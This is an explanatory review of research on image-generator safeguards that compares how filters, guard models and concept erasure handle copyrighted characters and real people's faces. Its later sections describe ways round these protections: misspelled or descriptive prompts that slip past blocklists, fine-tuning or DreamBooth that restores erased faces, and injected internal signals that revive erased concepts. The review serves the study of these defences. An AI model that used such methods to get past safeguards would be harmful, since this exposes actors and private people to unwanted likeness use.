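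Craig's occurrence rate was 34%, against 71% for Wonder Woman, mainly because the models often failed to draw him recognisably. They refused him less than half as often as they refused her. Refusals account for 15 of the 16 prompts that failed to produce Wonder Woman, but only 7 of the 37 that failed to produce Craig. When the models did answer, 98% of the Wonder Woman pictures were recognisable, compared with 39% of the Craig pictures. If the companies removed every filter and these rendering rates stayed the same, Wonder Woman would appear in about 55 of the 56 cases and Craig in about 22.

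The galleries show only two subjects and are meant as illustrations, but the same pattern holds across the whole benchmark. Celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories, after logos, and by far the lowest occurrence rate.

Hoag and colleagues suggest several reasons, one being that the descriptions of some celebrities were rather generic. The two examples support this. Llama's short description of Wonder Woman wrongly gives her golden hair, but it also mentions a tiara, a lasso and a red, blue and gold costume. Only one of the 41 pictures of her was unrecognisable, so the wrong hair colour hardly mattered. The description of Craig wrongly gives him dark hair, along with blue eyes, a strong jaw and perhaps some stubble, and it would fit many men even if the hair colour were right.

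Results from the open models support this explanation. These models refused no prompts, but they drew a recognisable subject from only 1% to 15% of the indirect celebrity prompts, depending on the model and prompt type. For superheroes, the range was 47% to 69%. Most of the gap in occurrence therefore appears even without a filter around the model.

Alternatively, developers may have filtered celebrities out of the training data or erased them from the model. The indirect prompts can't settle this, because a model will draw a stranger whether it has never seen Craig or has only been given a vague description of him. The prompts that named him are more useful. If his descriptions did no better than the average celebrity's, they produced about two of the 19 recognisable pictures, and the other 17 or so came from the 28 prompts with his name. The three strictest models probably refused six of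 those 28, leaving 22. On that estimate, most of the models that accepted his name could draw him, so few of their developers can have removed him completely.

Removing pictures from the training data may not work anyway. The appendix to *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows images from CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which allow sharing and reuse. Its training data included no copyrighted imagery of Marvel, Disney or Lucasfilm characters, but the model still drew recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man when given their names. The appendix pairs each with an example from the training set, so the model presumably learned them from openly licensed photographs of things like costumes and toys. Celebrities also appear in many openly licensed photographs.

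Developers could also let a request through and change the face in the result. This would protect the actor without a refusal, so the refusal rate wouldn't reflect it. DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting may well have kept some named celebrities out of its pictures in a similar way. The rewriting isn't needed to explain the results for descriptions, because DALL·E 3's 2% occurrence rate for 60-word celebrity descriptions is close to the 4% for FLUX.1-dev, which ran without rewriting.

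The detector may also have missed some celebrities who were in the pictures. It can name only people it has learned to recognise, so it may have counted a good likeness of a less famous actor as a stranger. Hoag and colleagues found that very famous subjects had an occurrence rate about 1.7 times that of less famous ones, and they suspect that the detector exaggerates the difference because it recognises very famous subjects better. The detector's tendency to answer yes too often is less worrying, because it can't explain why so few celebrities were found. The detector also evidently didn't mistake most strangers for celebrities, since it found a recognisable subject in only 1% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures from celebrity keyword lists.

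Vague descriptions are the best-supported of these explanations, at least for the indirect prompts. A low refusal rate may then be partly correct behaviour. If Gen-4 Image draws a recognisable person from only 2% of celebrity descriptions, even a perfect output classifier would have little to block.

That explanation fits GPT Image 1 less well. It refused 7% of the 60-word celebrity descriptions and drew a recognisable subject from another 15%. Even if every refusal prevented a recognisable picture, its safeguards stopped only 7 of every 22 such pictures, or about a third. The same calculation for superheroes gives 37 of every 66, or 56%. So GPT Image 1 treated the two categories differently even after allowing for how rarely it drew a recognisable celebrity. OpenAI's decision to allow public figures may fully explain the difference. Hoag and colleagues point out that measuring the safeguards'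 contribution would require running the same model with its guardrails on and off.

A description too vague to identify Craig protects him only from users who rely on descriptions. Typing his name gets around the vagueness, and uploading his photograph might too, though Sony AI did not test uploads.

### Newer models

Several of these models are already old. AWS's *Nova Canvas* lists September 30, 2026 as the end-of-life date for one of the three strictest. OpenAI has since released ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of how the newer systems handle characters and celebrities.

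*T2LSC-Bench* (September 2026) offers a small clue, although it was designed to test how precisely users can control parts of a picture, not safeguards. Six models each received 1,200 requests, and the providers' filters blocked 40 in total, all involving a Disney storefront. GPT-image-1.5, a successor to GPT Image 1, blocked 24 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 blocked 16. The other four models, two of them from Google, blocked none. Filters for studio property evidently still differ from company to company, but this result doesn't show how they treat faces.

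OpenAI's own testing doesn't show whether GPT Image 1's gap between superheroes and celebrities has closed. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI ran an automated test of the whole safety system, using difficult prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. OpenAI says the safeguards for version 2.5 rest on the same foundations, with some additions, but the card for that version gives no separate figures for copyrighted characters.

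Image quality has improved greatly. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (May 2026), professional annotators rated images from 18 models from 1 to 10. GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4, both of which Sony AI tested, scored 5.25 and 4.61 overall, while GPT Image 2 scored 9.10. For fidelity to the real world, GPT Image 2 scored 8.80 and GPT Image 1 scored 4.98. The annotators didn't judge whether faces looked like particular people, and a description such as dark hair and a strong jaw doesn't identify Daniel Craig, however good the model is. But when a user names an actor and the system accepts the prompt, a newer model is probably less likely to draw him so badly that he can't be recognized.

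## Does a filter built for one category catch another?

The evidence so far suggests that a filter built for one category mostly doesn't catch another. Nobody appears to have run the exact test, which would measure how many pictures of real people are blocked by a filter built only for characters. Researchers can get closer to this test by putting known filters around an open model than by using commercial systems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* for 14 kinds of content, including cartoon characters and political figures.

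### Known filters around an open model

The benchmark has 6,432 prompts in six groups: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. The researchers collected 143 pictures of Disney characters and 60 of Pokémon, then had GPT-4 write five prompts for each that included the character's name. The political figures are mostly leaders such as Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden. They are the benchmark's closest equivalent to a likeness category, since it has no category for actors or private people.

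Before testing any filter, Zhang and colleagues removed prompts that failed to produce the intended content in two newer generators. This avoids much of the problem with Sony AI's celebrity results.

The main measure is the risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one of two generated images is risky. A small vision-language model classifies each image using a description of what to look for, such as a recognisable Tinker Bell. On images that people had labelled risky, it caught 96% of the political figures and 85% of the characters.

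The researchers attached each filter to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that is long outdated but works as a test bed. Without a filter, the model's risk ratio was 0.826 for cartoon characters and 0.914 for political figures. So even an old open model draws politicians at least as readily as characters when the prompt names them.

Because the categories start from different levels, it helps to compare relative reductions:

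$$\text{relative reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{risk ratio with the filter}}{\text{risk ratio without the filter}}$$

An image filter for nudity, for example, lowered the risk ratio for explicit pornography from 0.976 to 0.172, a relative reduction of 82%. The table lists the relative reductions for four filters and seven of the categories.

| Category | Risk ratio without a filter | Nudity filter (images) | Q16 filter (images) | Unsafe-text filter (prompts) | Keyword filter (prompts) |
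|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 0.976 | 82% | 15% | 99% | 98% |
| Weapons and conflict | 0.846 | 4% | 57% | 87% | 74% |
| Blood | 0.676 | 1% | 73% | 61% | 83% |
| Theft and robbery | 0.727 | 6% | 64% | 88% | 93% |
| Logos | 0.737 | 0% | 2% | 15% | 97% |
| Cartoon characters | 0.826 | 0.4% | 4% | 29% | 96% |
| Political figures | 0.914 | 0.2% | 17% | 66% | 81% |

### What each filter learned

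The nudity filter had almost no effect on other categories. With it, the risk ratio fell from 0.826 to 0.823 for characters and from 0.914 to 0.912 for political figures. The ratio for theft fell slightly more, from 0.727 to 0.682, but that is a reduction of only 6%.

Like OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, the filter is a small classifier on top of a general-purpose image encoder. The encoder's output probably contains enough information to tell Elsa from Vladimir Putin. But the classifier learned only which parts of that output indicate nudity, so it ignores the rest. A classifier trained to detect Elsa would presumably miss Putin for the same reason.

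Q16, the other image filter, is designed to detect inappropriate images in general. It caught many scenes of blood, weapons and robbery but missed most pornography, so even two filters for "unsafe" images can cover quite different content. It reduced characters by only 4%. The 17% reduction for political figures may be due to the rest of the image, since some of these prompts ask for mocking or hostile scenes. Q16 also reduced political metaphors, a separate category full of caricature and satire, by 33%. If this explanation is right, the filter would do little to block an ordinary portrait of the same politician.

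The filter for unsafe text transferred in part. It lowered the risk ratio by 29% for characters, to 0.588, and by 66% for political figures, to 0.307. There are two reasons to discount these reductions as evidence of protection, even the larger one for political figures.

Zhang and colleagues report the filters' results only on risky prompts, so a useless filter that refused every request would score 100% in every column. The logo prompts offer a rough check, because a filter for unsafe text shouldn't block a car with a Toyota badge. The unsafe-text filter still reduced logos by 15%. If that is roughly how often it blocks harmless text, about half of its effect on characters may be false alarms.

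The other reason is that the political prompts often combined a politician with satire or criticism, and the same filter reduced political metaphors by 81%. Provocative words near the name may therefore have triggered it, and a request for a picture of the politician eating lunch might well have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues didn't separate neutral requests from hostile ones, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

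The keyword filter did well nearly everywhere, but this isn't transfer of coverage, because the filter had keywords for every category. Its 198 keywords for characters and 202 for political figures were names taken from the benchmark's own prompts, which were also used to test it. The result is a good example of transfer of method, but the test was about as easy as it could be. It shows that a list works when the operator already knows every name that users will type.

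The 81% figure for politicians probably understates how effective the keyword list can be. In a separate check, the keywords matched every character prompt and 99.8% of the prompts for political figures. The reported risk ratios of 0.030 for characters and 0.178 for political figures are inconsistent with that check, because a filter that blocked every matched prompt should have left almost no risk.

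A name list can also cover real people by accident. The character keywords include "Anna", "Alice" and "Archie", so a simple match would block a request for Anna Wintour because she shares a first name with a Disney princess. It would also block a birthday card for anyone called Alice.

Zhang and colleagues also combined all four filters. The risk ratio for characters was 0.030, the same as with the keyword list alone. For political figures it was 0.177, compared with 0.178 for the list alone. Adding the three trained filters to the list of names made essentially no difference in these two categories.

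None of the filters was trained to block characters, so the results don't directly show what a character filter would do for real people. They make broad coverage unlikely, because the image filters had so little effect outside the content they were meant for. The training pictures could still matter. A filter that learned Wonder Woman from comics might react mostly to drawings and let photographs of actors through. If it was trained on many film stills, it might learn something about the face of the actor who plays her and block pictures of that actor in other clothes too. That still wouldn't lead it to block other actors.

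### Training on one category, testing on the rest

A cleaner design is to build one safeguard per category and test each on the other categories. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for sexual, violent, disturbing and political content. Its safeguard is a learned prompt rather than a filter. The system appends this string of numbers to every request to steer Stable Diffusion 1.4 towards a safe picture. The political category only partly concerns likeness, because it covers protests, ballot boxes, hateful symbols and negative stereotypes as well as politicians.

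With the safeguard trained on political content, 12.5% of the pictures from political prompts were unsafe. With the safeguards trained on the other three categories, between 30% and 35% were unsafe. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a closely related model, produced unsafe pictures for 37% of political prompts when it had no protection. Against that rough baseline, the political safeguard cut the share of unsafe pictures by about 66% in relative terms, while the other three cut it by only 5% to 18%.

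Elsewhere the safeguards transferred much better. The one trained on violence cut the share of unsafe pictures from sexual prompts from roughly 72% to 21.5%. On violent prompts, the safeguard trained on sexual content left 15% of pictures unsafe, compared with 22% for the one trained on violence. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because their violent training and test prompts didn't match well.

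Transfer was also stronger in one direction than the other. The political safeguard reduced unsafe sexual pictures to about 41%, a far larger effect than the sexual safeguard had on political ones. So even if a safeguard for actors also blocked superheroes, a safeguard for superheroes might not block actors.

*PromptSafe* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for another learned safeguard for image generators. The safeguard kept the share of unsafe pictures very low on prompts about self-harm, shocking content, hate, illegal activity and harassment, even though its training had excluded all five categories. These categories may share more with the training material than a famous face does, since blood, weapons and distress can appear in several of them. An ordinary picture of a famous actor contains nothing visibly unsafe for such a safeguard to detect.

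### Can a guard model cover a new category from a written rule?

A guard model might avoid this problem, because an operator can edit its policy. Adding a sentence about actors would reuse the method rather than show that the original policy already covered them, but it would take only a minute.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains a small test of this idea. They gave six general vision-language models, with no extra training for the task, a one-sentence definition of each category and showed them pictures that people had already labelled as risky. All six models flagged between 96% and 98% of the pictures of political figures, but for cartoon characters the results ranged from 0.4% to 91%. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the smallest model flagged 52% of the cartoon characters, the middle one 0.4% and the largest 91%.

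The wording of the definitions may explain part of this. The rule for politicians covered "any image depicting political leaders or public officials", which a model can check from the image alone. The rule for characters covered "unauthorized use", and a picture of Elsa doesn't show whether Disney approved it. The rule for logos was similar, and the six models flagged between 0.1% and 64% of logos. When the researchers replaced the general definitions with specific descriptions of what to look for, every model flagged between 73% and 86% of the characters.

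These figures are encouraging for likeness protection. A short rule against real politicians seems to work immediately, and models can apparently recognise many of the faces. But every picture in this comparison broke the rule, so a model that flagged any man in a suit behind a lectern would also have scored well. The benchmark has no matching figures for lookalikes or ordinary people.

### Guard models under unfamiliar policies

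Training a guard model for safety can make it worse at following new rules. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested this with pairs of pictures, one of them a copy in which an image editor had changed only the offending part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the pictures under five written policies, from one that allowed everything to one that banned even kissing.

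The researchers then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a single policy and tested them on all five. A model trained with ordinary examples under the most permissive policy learned to call everything safe. It scored 100 under that policy and 0 under the other four. This is an extreme case, since its training contained no unsafe examples.

Training on a stricter, more conventional policy lowered the model's F1 score under the strictest policy from 70 to 58 (out of 100), but raised its scores under two of the other policies. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and gets a reward for correct ones, caused smaller losses. So "collapse" fairly describes the permissive case, but is too strong for some of the others.

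Existing guard models did poorly too. QwenGuard-7B scored 85 on the benchmark designed for its own policy but averaged 33 across these five. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model without this kind of safety training, averaged 49. A guard model tuned on a company's current rules may not follow a new rule about actors as well as it follows the old ones.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) presents the most detailed test of this kind. The test pairs each of 265 pictures with several policies, making 2,000 cases. The researchers wrote 28 policies for realistic settings such as a stock-photo site, a school platform or a pharmacy. In each case, the guard model reads seven policies at once, one for each category of risk, and must block the picture if it breaks any of them.

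To label the pictures, the researchers had three vision-language models record simple facts about them, such as whether a picture contains a brand logo or a celebrity's face. They took the majority answer on each fact and applied each policy to these answers as a fixed logical rule. Anyone can therefore trace a label back to the facts and the rule that produced it.

A guard model can do fairly well on such a test without reading the policies. Half the cases require a block, so a model that blocks everything is right 50% of the time and has an F1 score of 67. Song and colleagues therefore introduced the Policy Shift Score, or PSS. Suppose a photograph shows a shoe with a visible Nike logo. One policy, for a creative tool, allows it, and another, for protecting brands, blocks it. The model gets credit only if it decides correctly under both. For one picture and one category, let $F$ be the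 number of such pairs of cases with opposite correct answers, and let $C$ be the number in which the model gets both right. With $M$ combinations of picture and category,

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M}\frac{C_g}{F_g}$$

A model that always blocks gets a PSS of zero. One of the small general models came close to always blocking under one set of policies, with an F1 score of 66 but a PSS of only 2.

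The researchers trained their own guard model, also called PolicyShiftGuard, in two stages. It first learned to follow policies whose order and labels kept changing, so it couldn't rely on their position in the prompt. It then saw the same picture under one policy that blocks it and another that allows it. If $s$ is the model's score for the answer "block", the training penalty for each pair is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - (s_{\text{blocking policy}} - s_{\text{allowing policy}})\bigr)$$

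The penalty disappears only when the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least the margin $m$. Since the picture is identical, the model has to use the text. Without this comparison, the larger model's average F1 score dropped from 77 to 59, even though it saw the same number of extra examples.

Song and colleagues kept 12 of the 28 policies out of training. The larger version of PolicyShiftGuard was right in 86% of cases on the 16 policies used in training and 70% on the 12 new ones. Its PSS fell much less, from 74 to 70. The smaller version's accuracy fell further, from 87% to 61%. People who took the same test were right 90% of the time on the new policies.

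The researchers hadn't trained the commercial models, so all the policies were new to them. On the 12 held-out policies, Gemini 3 Flash Preview was right in 78% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 69% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. Gemini was more accurate than the specialised model on these policies, but its PSS was lower, at 56. Specialised guard models from other developers had PSS values of about 10 or less. Newer general models may well do better than these.

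The larger PolicyShiftGuard also scored 62 on the five policies that Piao and colleagues wrote, 13 points above the model it was built from. This is probably the best evidence that training on many changing policies helps a model apply rules from a different author.

### Characters and celebrities in the policies

Song and colleagues record characters and celebrity faces as separate facts, so their system could in principle allow one and block the other. Their policies on intellectual property and brands treat the two as follows:

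| Policy | Characters | Celebrity faces | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock photos | Block | Block | Training and testing |
| Creative assistant | Allow | Allow | Testing only |
| Brand protection | Allow | Allow | Testing only |
| Celebrity news | Allow | Allow | Training only |
| Fan convention | Allow | Block | Training only |

Only the policy for fan conventions separates characters from celebrities, and the researchers used it only for training. The two new policies allow both characters and celebrities and differ only on logos and product sketches, so only those can change the right answer. The larger PolicyShiftGuard was right in 81% of the new cases in this category, but that figure doesn't show whether a rule about characters carries over to actors, or whether the model could follow a new rule that protects only actors. Researchers could test the second by leaving the fan-convention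 policy out of training and using it as a test case.

The privacy category comes closer to covering private people. One of its policies, for a street-view service, blocks any clear human face, famous or not. A guard model can follow that rule without identifying anyone, much like the face detector in OpenAI's video service. The larger PolicyShiftGuard was right in 91% of cases on the two privacy policies used in its training.

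The guard model was right in only 15% of cases under the new privacy policy. That policy is for a service that verifies identity documents, and it blocks every picture that doesn't contain an identity document or bank card, even a holiday snapshot. The model had mostly learned to block such documents and let harmless pictures through. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was right in 92% of the same cases, so the rule was clear enough. An operator who wanted to allow only faces with recorded consent would be writing a similar rule that blocks by default, and a guard model that does well on ordinary bans may not handle it.

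### New categories without a new rule

A guard model could also detect a problem that no rule mentions. *ProGuard* (2025) tests this by deleting half the categories from a list of risks and checking whether models can tell if unsafe content falls under the remaining ones. Most models struggled. The guard model trained for this did better, and it could suggest a sensible name for the missing category about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the content in this test was visibly unsafe, whereas the problem with a picture of an actor is usually just the lack of consent.

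Adding written policies to a guard model's training isn't a general solution either. *UniGuard* (2026) tested this approach, and its model's score rose from 65 to 70 on a benchmark with similar policies but barely improved on two others.

Some developers use several specialist guard models instead of one that covers everything. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes RouteGuard, which directs each conversation to specialist models. In tests on 32,460 samples in 15 unsafe categories, it consistently outperformed single guard models. Over a third of the unsafe samples belonged to more than one category, just as a picture of an actor dressed as Wonder Woman shows both a protected character and a real person's face. To cover a new threat, the operator adds a specialist and updates the component that directs conversations, without retraining the other guards. The tests used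 conversations, not pictures, but a company could organise image filters in the same way, with one specialist for characters and another for faces.

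## Can the ability to draw a character or a person be removed from the model?

Researchers can remove most of a model's ability to draw a named character or celebrity, but doing so often damages other pictures, and the ability can return when somebody trains the model further. Filters leave the ability in place. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* describes users getting around Sora 2's filters and argues that the filters keep failing because the model still has the ability. Sora could imitate the Nintendo game Animal Crossing only because it had learned from recordings of the game. On this view, OpenAI would have to remove such material from the training data and retrain the model at great expense, and Sora probably wouldn't work without that material.

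The argument is partly right, since getting past a filter is useless if the model can't draw the subject. But an output classifier can check a finished video regardless of what the model has learned, and 404 Media concedes that such checks are effective, though more expensive.

Retraining is slow and may not work either. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *MACE* that retraining Stable Diffusion would take more than 150,000 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They counted 743 exposed body parts in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 586 in pictures from version 2.1, which its developers had trained from scratch on a collection filtered to remove explicit images. Their own method, a form of concept erasure, reduced the count to 111 by editing version 1.4 without retraining it from scratch.

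### How erasure changes a model

One way to make prompts for Wonder Woman produce a replacement, such as "a woman", is to edit the weights by formula. A text encoder turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. Matrices inside the generator then convert these lists into signals that control where each word affects the picture and what it adds there. Let $W$ be one of these matrices and $W'$ the edited version. Let $t_i$ be the list for a word in a prompt about Wonder Woman, and $r_i$ the list for the same word when "a woman" replaces her name. Let $p_j$ be the lists for words whose effect should stay the same. The developer looks for the $W'$ that minimises

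$$\sum_i \lVert W't_i - Wr_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert W'p_j - Wp_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum is small when the edited model treats a prompt for Wonder Woman like a prompt for any woman. The second sum penalizes damage, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. An exact formula gives the best $W'$, so the developer can calculate it in one step.

Lu and colleagues use this formula only for the words around the name, because those words also carry information about the subject. In one demonstration, the model still drew a puppy after they replaced the numbers for "puppy" with those for the end of the prompt. For the name itself, they use fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights gradually on example pictures. They train a small add-on for each name that stops it from affecting the part of the picture where the subject would appear, then merge the add-ons into the model.

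Erasing one person from an image generator can also damage its portraits of people who share that person's name. A portrait starts as a vague outline that could be anybody, and the identity emerges in later steps. Lu and colleagues therefore concentrate the training on those later steps, so that erasing Bill Clinton does less harm to the model's portraits of Bill Murray.

Developers can also steer the model at generation time, pushing each half-finished picture away from a list of unwanted words without changing the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can switch the steering off. A less common approach, pruning, removes the parts of the network that respond most to the unwanted concept, according to *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026).

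### Characters and politicians compared

In their benchmark of risky prompts, Zhang and colleagues tested all three main approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with separate versions for cartoon characters and political figures. The table gives the risk ratios and FID, which here measures how much the model's pictures for 3,000 ordinary prompts changed (higher means more change).

| Method | Approach | Risk ratio, characters | Risk ratio, politicians | FID, characters | FID, politicians |
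|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.826 | 0.914 | – | – |
| Negative prompt | Steering | 0.567 | 0.662 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| SLD | Steering | 0.646 | 0.644 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| Safree | Steering | 0.545 | 0.671 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| UCE | Formula | 0.545 | 0.239 | 50.2 | 29.6 |
| SPEED | Formula | 0.854 | 0.201 | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| MACE | Fine-tuning | 0.281 | 0.005 | 41.9 | 31.1 |
| TRCE | Fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.059 | 22.5 | 11.1 |

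Steering helped only a little with either politicians or characters. The methods that change the weights did much better on politicians than on characters. SPEED cut the risk ratio for politicians by 78% in relative terms but slightly raised it for characters. RECE, another formula method, made the model unusable in both categories.

Every method that changed the weights also altered ordinary pictures more when the targets were characters than when they were politicians. Erasing characters with MACE lowered the score for how well ordinary pictures matched their prompts from 31.0 to 23.9, while erasing politicians lowered it to 25.7. TRCE did best on characters and kept this score at 30.4.

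Zhang and colleagues blame the variety of the characters. "A person" could replace any of the politicians, but no single replacement suits Tinker Bell, Winnie the Pooh and the rat from *Ratatouille*. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Its method erases related concepts in groups, and according to the paper, suppression may be weaker when the concepts have little in common.

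The test may also have favoured politicians. The researchers gave each method only 50 keywords per category, although the prompts contained about 200 names in each. Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden together account for about 19% of the labels for political figures, while the three characters listed first account for about 1% each. If no character is more common than those three, 50 names would cover at most half of the character prompts.

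Even so, TRCE reduced the risk ratio for characters by 81%, so it probably suppressed many characters that weren't on its list. Erasing dozens of characters may therefore partly protect others.

### What erasure does to everyone else

Erasing one character seems to have almost no effect on how well the model draws others. *SPEED* (2025) tested an older method, ConAbl, by erasing Snoopy, and the score for how well pictures matched his name fell from 28.5 to 25.4. Mickey Mouse's score stayed at 26.6, and Pikachu's and Hello Kitty's barely changed. If erasing Snoopy doesn't protect Mickey Mouse, it is very unlikely to protect an actor.

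Researchers try to prevent such spillover. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) also erases Snoopy, and counts changes to pictures of Mickey Mouse, dogs and legislators as damage. Its method changed all of these pictures less than an earlier method did. So as erasure improves, a safeguard for characters will probably protect real people even less.

When spillover occurs, it mostly affects similar things. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), after a method called Receler erased "cat", a classifier's accuracy on pictures of tigers fell from 100% to 27%, while its accuracy on houses and hot air balloons stayed at 100%. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "cup" cut accuracy on wine glasses from over 90% to under 50% with every method the researchers used.

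Faces resemble one another more than most objects do, so erasing one person can easily alter another. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) pairs people whose generated portraits are similar by a computer's measure, such as Barack Obama and Joe Biden. Several earlier methods noticeably changed the second person's face when they erased the first. This protects the second person poorly, since a slightly distorted Biden may still be recognisable. Erasing Wonder Woman may affect her actor more than anyone else, but none of these experiments tested a character paired with the actor who plays them.

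In the largest early test on real people, Lu and colleagues tried to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while keeping 100 others. A celebrity detector recognised 96.5% of the model's pictures of the first group before erasure and 4.3% after. Recognition of the celebrities they wanted to keep also fell, from 93.9% to 84.6%. The balance between erasing and preserving worsened as the list grew from 10 names to 100, and Lu and colleagues warned that this could prevent developers from erasing thousands.

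The method in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) has since erased a hundred celebrities in 4.3 seconds on a single A100, with little reported damage to others. That weakens 404 Media's point about expense, at least for famous people in an open image model. Erasing thousands would be a harder test, and the developer would still have to know whom to erase.

### Erased subjects can come back

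Erasing a subject from a model may only suppress it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues showed this in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). They erased the same 100 celebrities with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities, without trying to bring the erased ones back. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector recognised the erased subject, for four of the methods. It also covers a separate test in which they erased Iron Man and then trained on other characters.

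| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after further training | Iron Man, after erasure | Iron Man, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 0% | 10% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 0% | 37% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 10% | 27% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

The erased celebrities reappeared more often than Iron Man did, but this doesn't prove that faces are harder to erase permanently. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased a hundred people but only one character, and they used different detectors for the people and the character.

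UCE's near-perfect result may come with damage to ordinary pictures. In Lu and colleagues' tests, that damage was severe once UCE was used to erase more than ten celebrities.

Suriyakumar and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that some of the erased ability must return whenever later training changes the model in directions that overlap with what was erased. They also saw erased subjects appear in images when the prompt hadn't asked for them. After further training, one model from which cars had been erased drew a car when asked for an aeroplane.

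This matters most for models that anyone can download. A user who fine-tunes such a model for an unrelated purpose can accidentally restore its ability to draw an erased actor. A user can also restore it deliberately by teaching the model the actor's face from a few photographs with DreamBooth, a common technique. On a closed service, users can't change the weights, but the company's own updates could undo an erasure, so it would have to test for erased subjects after each update.

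In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) try to make erasure last longer. They found that some parts of the network stay close to their original state during later training, so changes made there are easily undone. Their method avoids those parts when erasing a subject, and the erased subjects returned less readily. Developers who publish a model still can't control what users train it on.

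Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested whether a model edited to erase a subject could still draw it without further training. They recorded how the original model's internal signals changed when a prompt named the subject, then added part of that change to the edited model's signals. With the erasure method UCE, this brought bicycles back in every test picture and cats in 76%. Most artistic styles and copyrighted subjects returned less often. Depending on the erasure method, a detector found Pikachu in up to 25% of the pictures, Spider-Man in up to 55% and a *Star Wars* stormtrooper in up to 78%. Adding random signals of the same size rarely had any effect.

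Shi and colleagues caution that the added signals came from the original model, so they may have supplied the missing knowledge instead of uncovering knowledge that was still there. The test also included no real people.

### Erasure in video models

Most of these experiments used the outdated Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers have since adapted erasure to newer designs, including video generators, but the evidence for video is thinner. According to *FADE* (2026), earlier researchers had tested their video methods on only one concept or unsafe category at a time, so none of them had tried anything like erasing 100 celebrities at once.

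*T2VUnlearning* (2025) tests erasure on five public figures, including Angela Merkel and Barack Obama. The researchers erased one person at a time and used a face-recognition network to compare the faces in short clips with the real people. Erasure weakened the person's likeness in several video models, and in one, HunyuanVideo, it left the other four likenesses largely unaffected.

Results for objects suggest that erasure from video models is often incomplete. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), the average recognition rate for ten kinds of object in one video model was 56% without erasure. It fell to 27% with a negative prompt and to 7% with T2VUnlearning, though the rate for churches was still 19% with T2VUnlearning.

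### A face the model never learned

All of these methods require the developer to specify a target in advance. For a famous person, the name is usually enough. The model may not have learned to link a private person's name to their face, in which case there is no link to erase. If a user uploads a photograph of that person, the generator copies the face from the photograph.

Researchers can erase some people from generators that take a face as input. For portrait generators that take the scene from a prompt and the face from a photograph, *IREU* (2026) retrains the component that reads the photograph, so that pictures of a chosen person no longer produce that person's face. *PIU* (2026) does something similar for a generator that works from a numerical description of a face, and shifts the result towards a substitute face. A check with a second face-recognition system confirmed that the likeness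 had weakened.

A developer could use such a method to protect a private person who asks, but would typically need at least one photograph of her. A woman whose former partner uploads a holiday picture of her has probably never asked the developer for protection. The generator can copy her face because it can copy almost anyone's, and removing that general ability would also stop users from animating pictures of themselves.

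## Do the same substitutions defeat both kinds of safeguard?

Misspelling a name can get a request past a blocklist, whether the name belongs to a character or a real person. Replacing the name with a description works much better for characters than for people, mainly because a description of a face rarely identifies anyone. Both substitutions depend on the model's ability to reproduce the character or person, which erasure is meant to remove and filters leave in place.

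### Why a changed prompt can still work

A blocklist checks only letters, but the generator works from the numbers that its text encoder produces, having learned which numbers go with which shapes and colours. Two prompts without a word in common can lead to much the same picture if their numbers are close. Researchers often measure closeness between two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

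$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of how such substitutions work for characters. For each of 50 characters, the researchers generated 100 descriptions that left out the name, then ranked them by how close their embeddings (the numbers a model uses to represent text) were to the name's. The closest descriptions produced recognisable images of about half the characters, and the most distant produced 16 of the 50.

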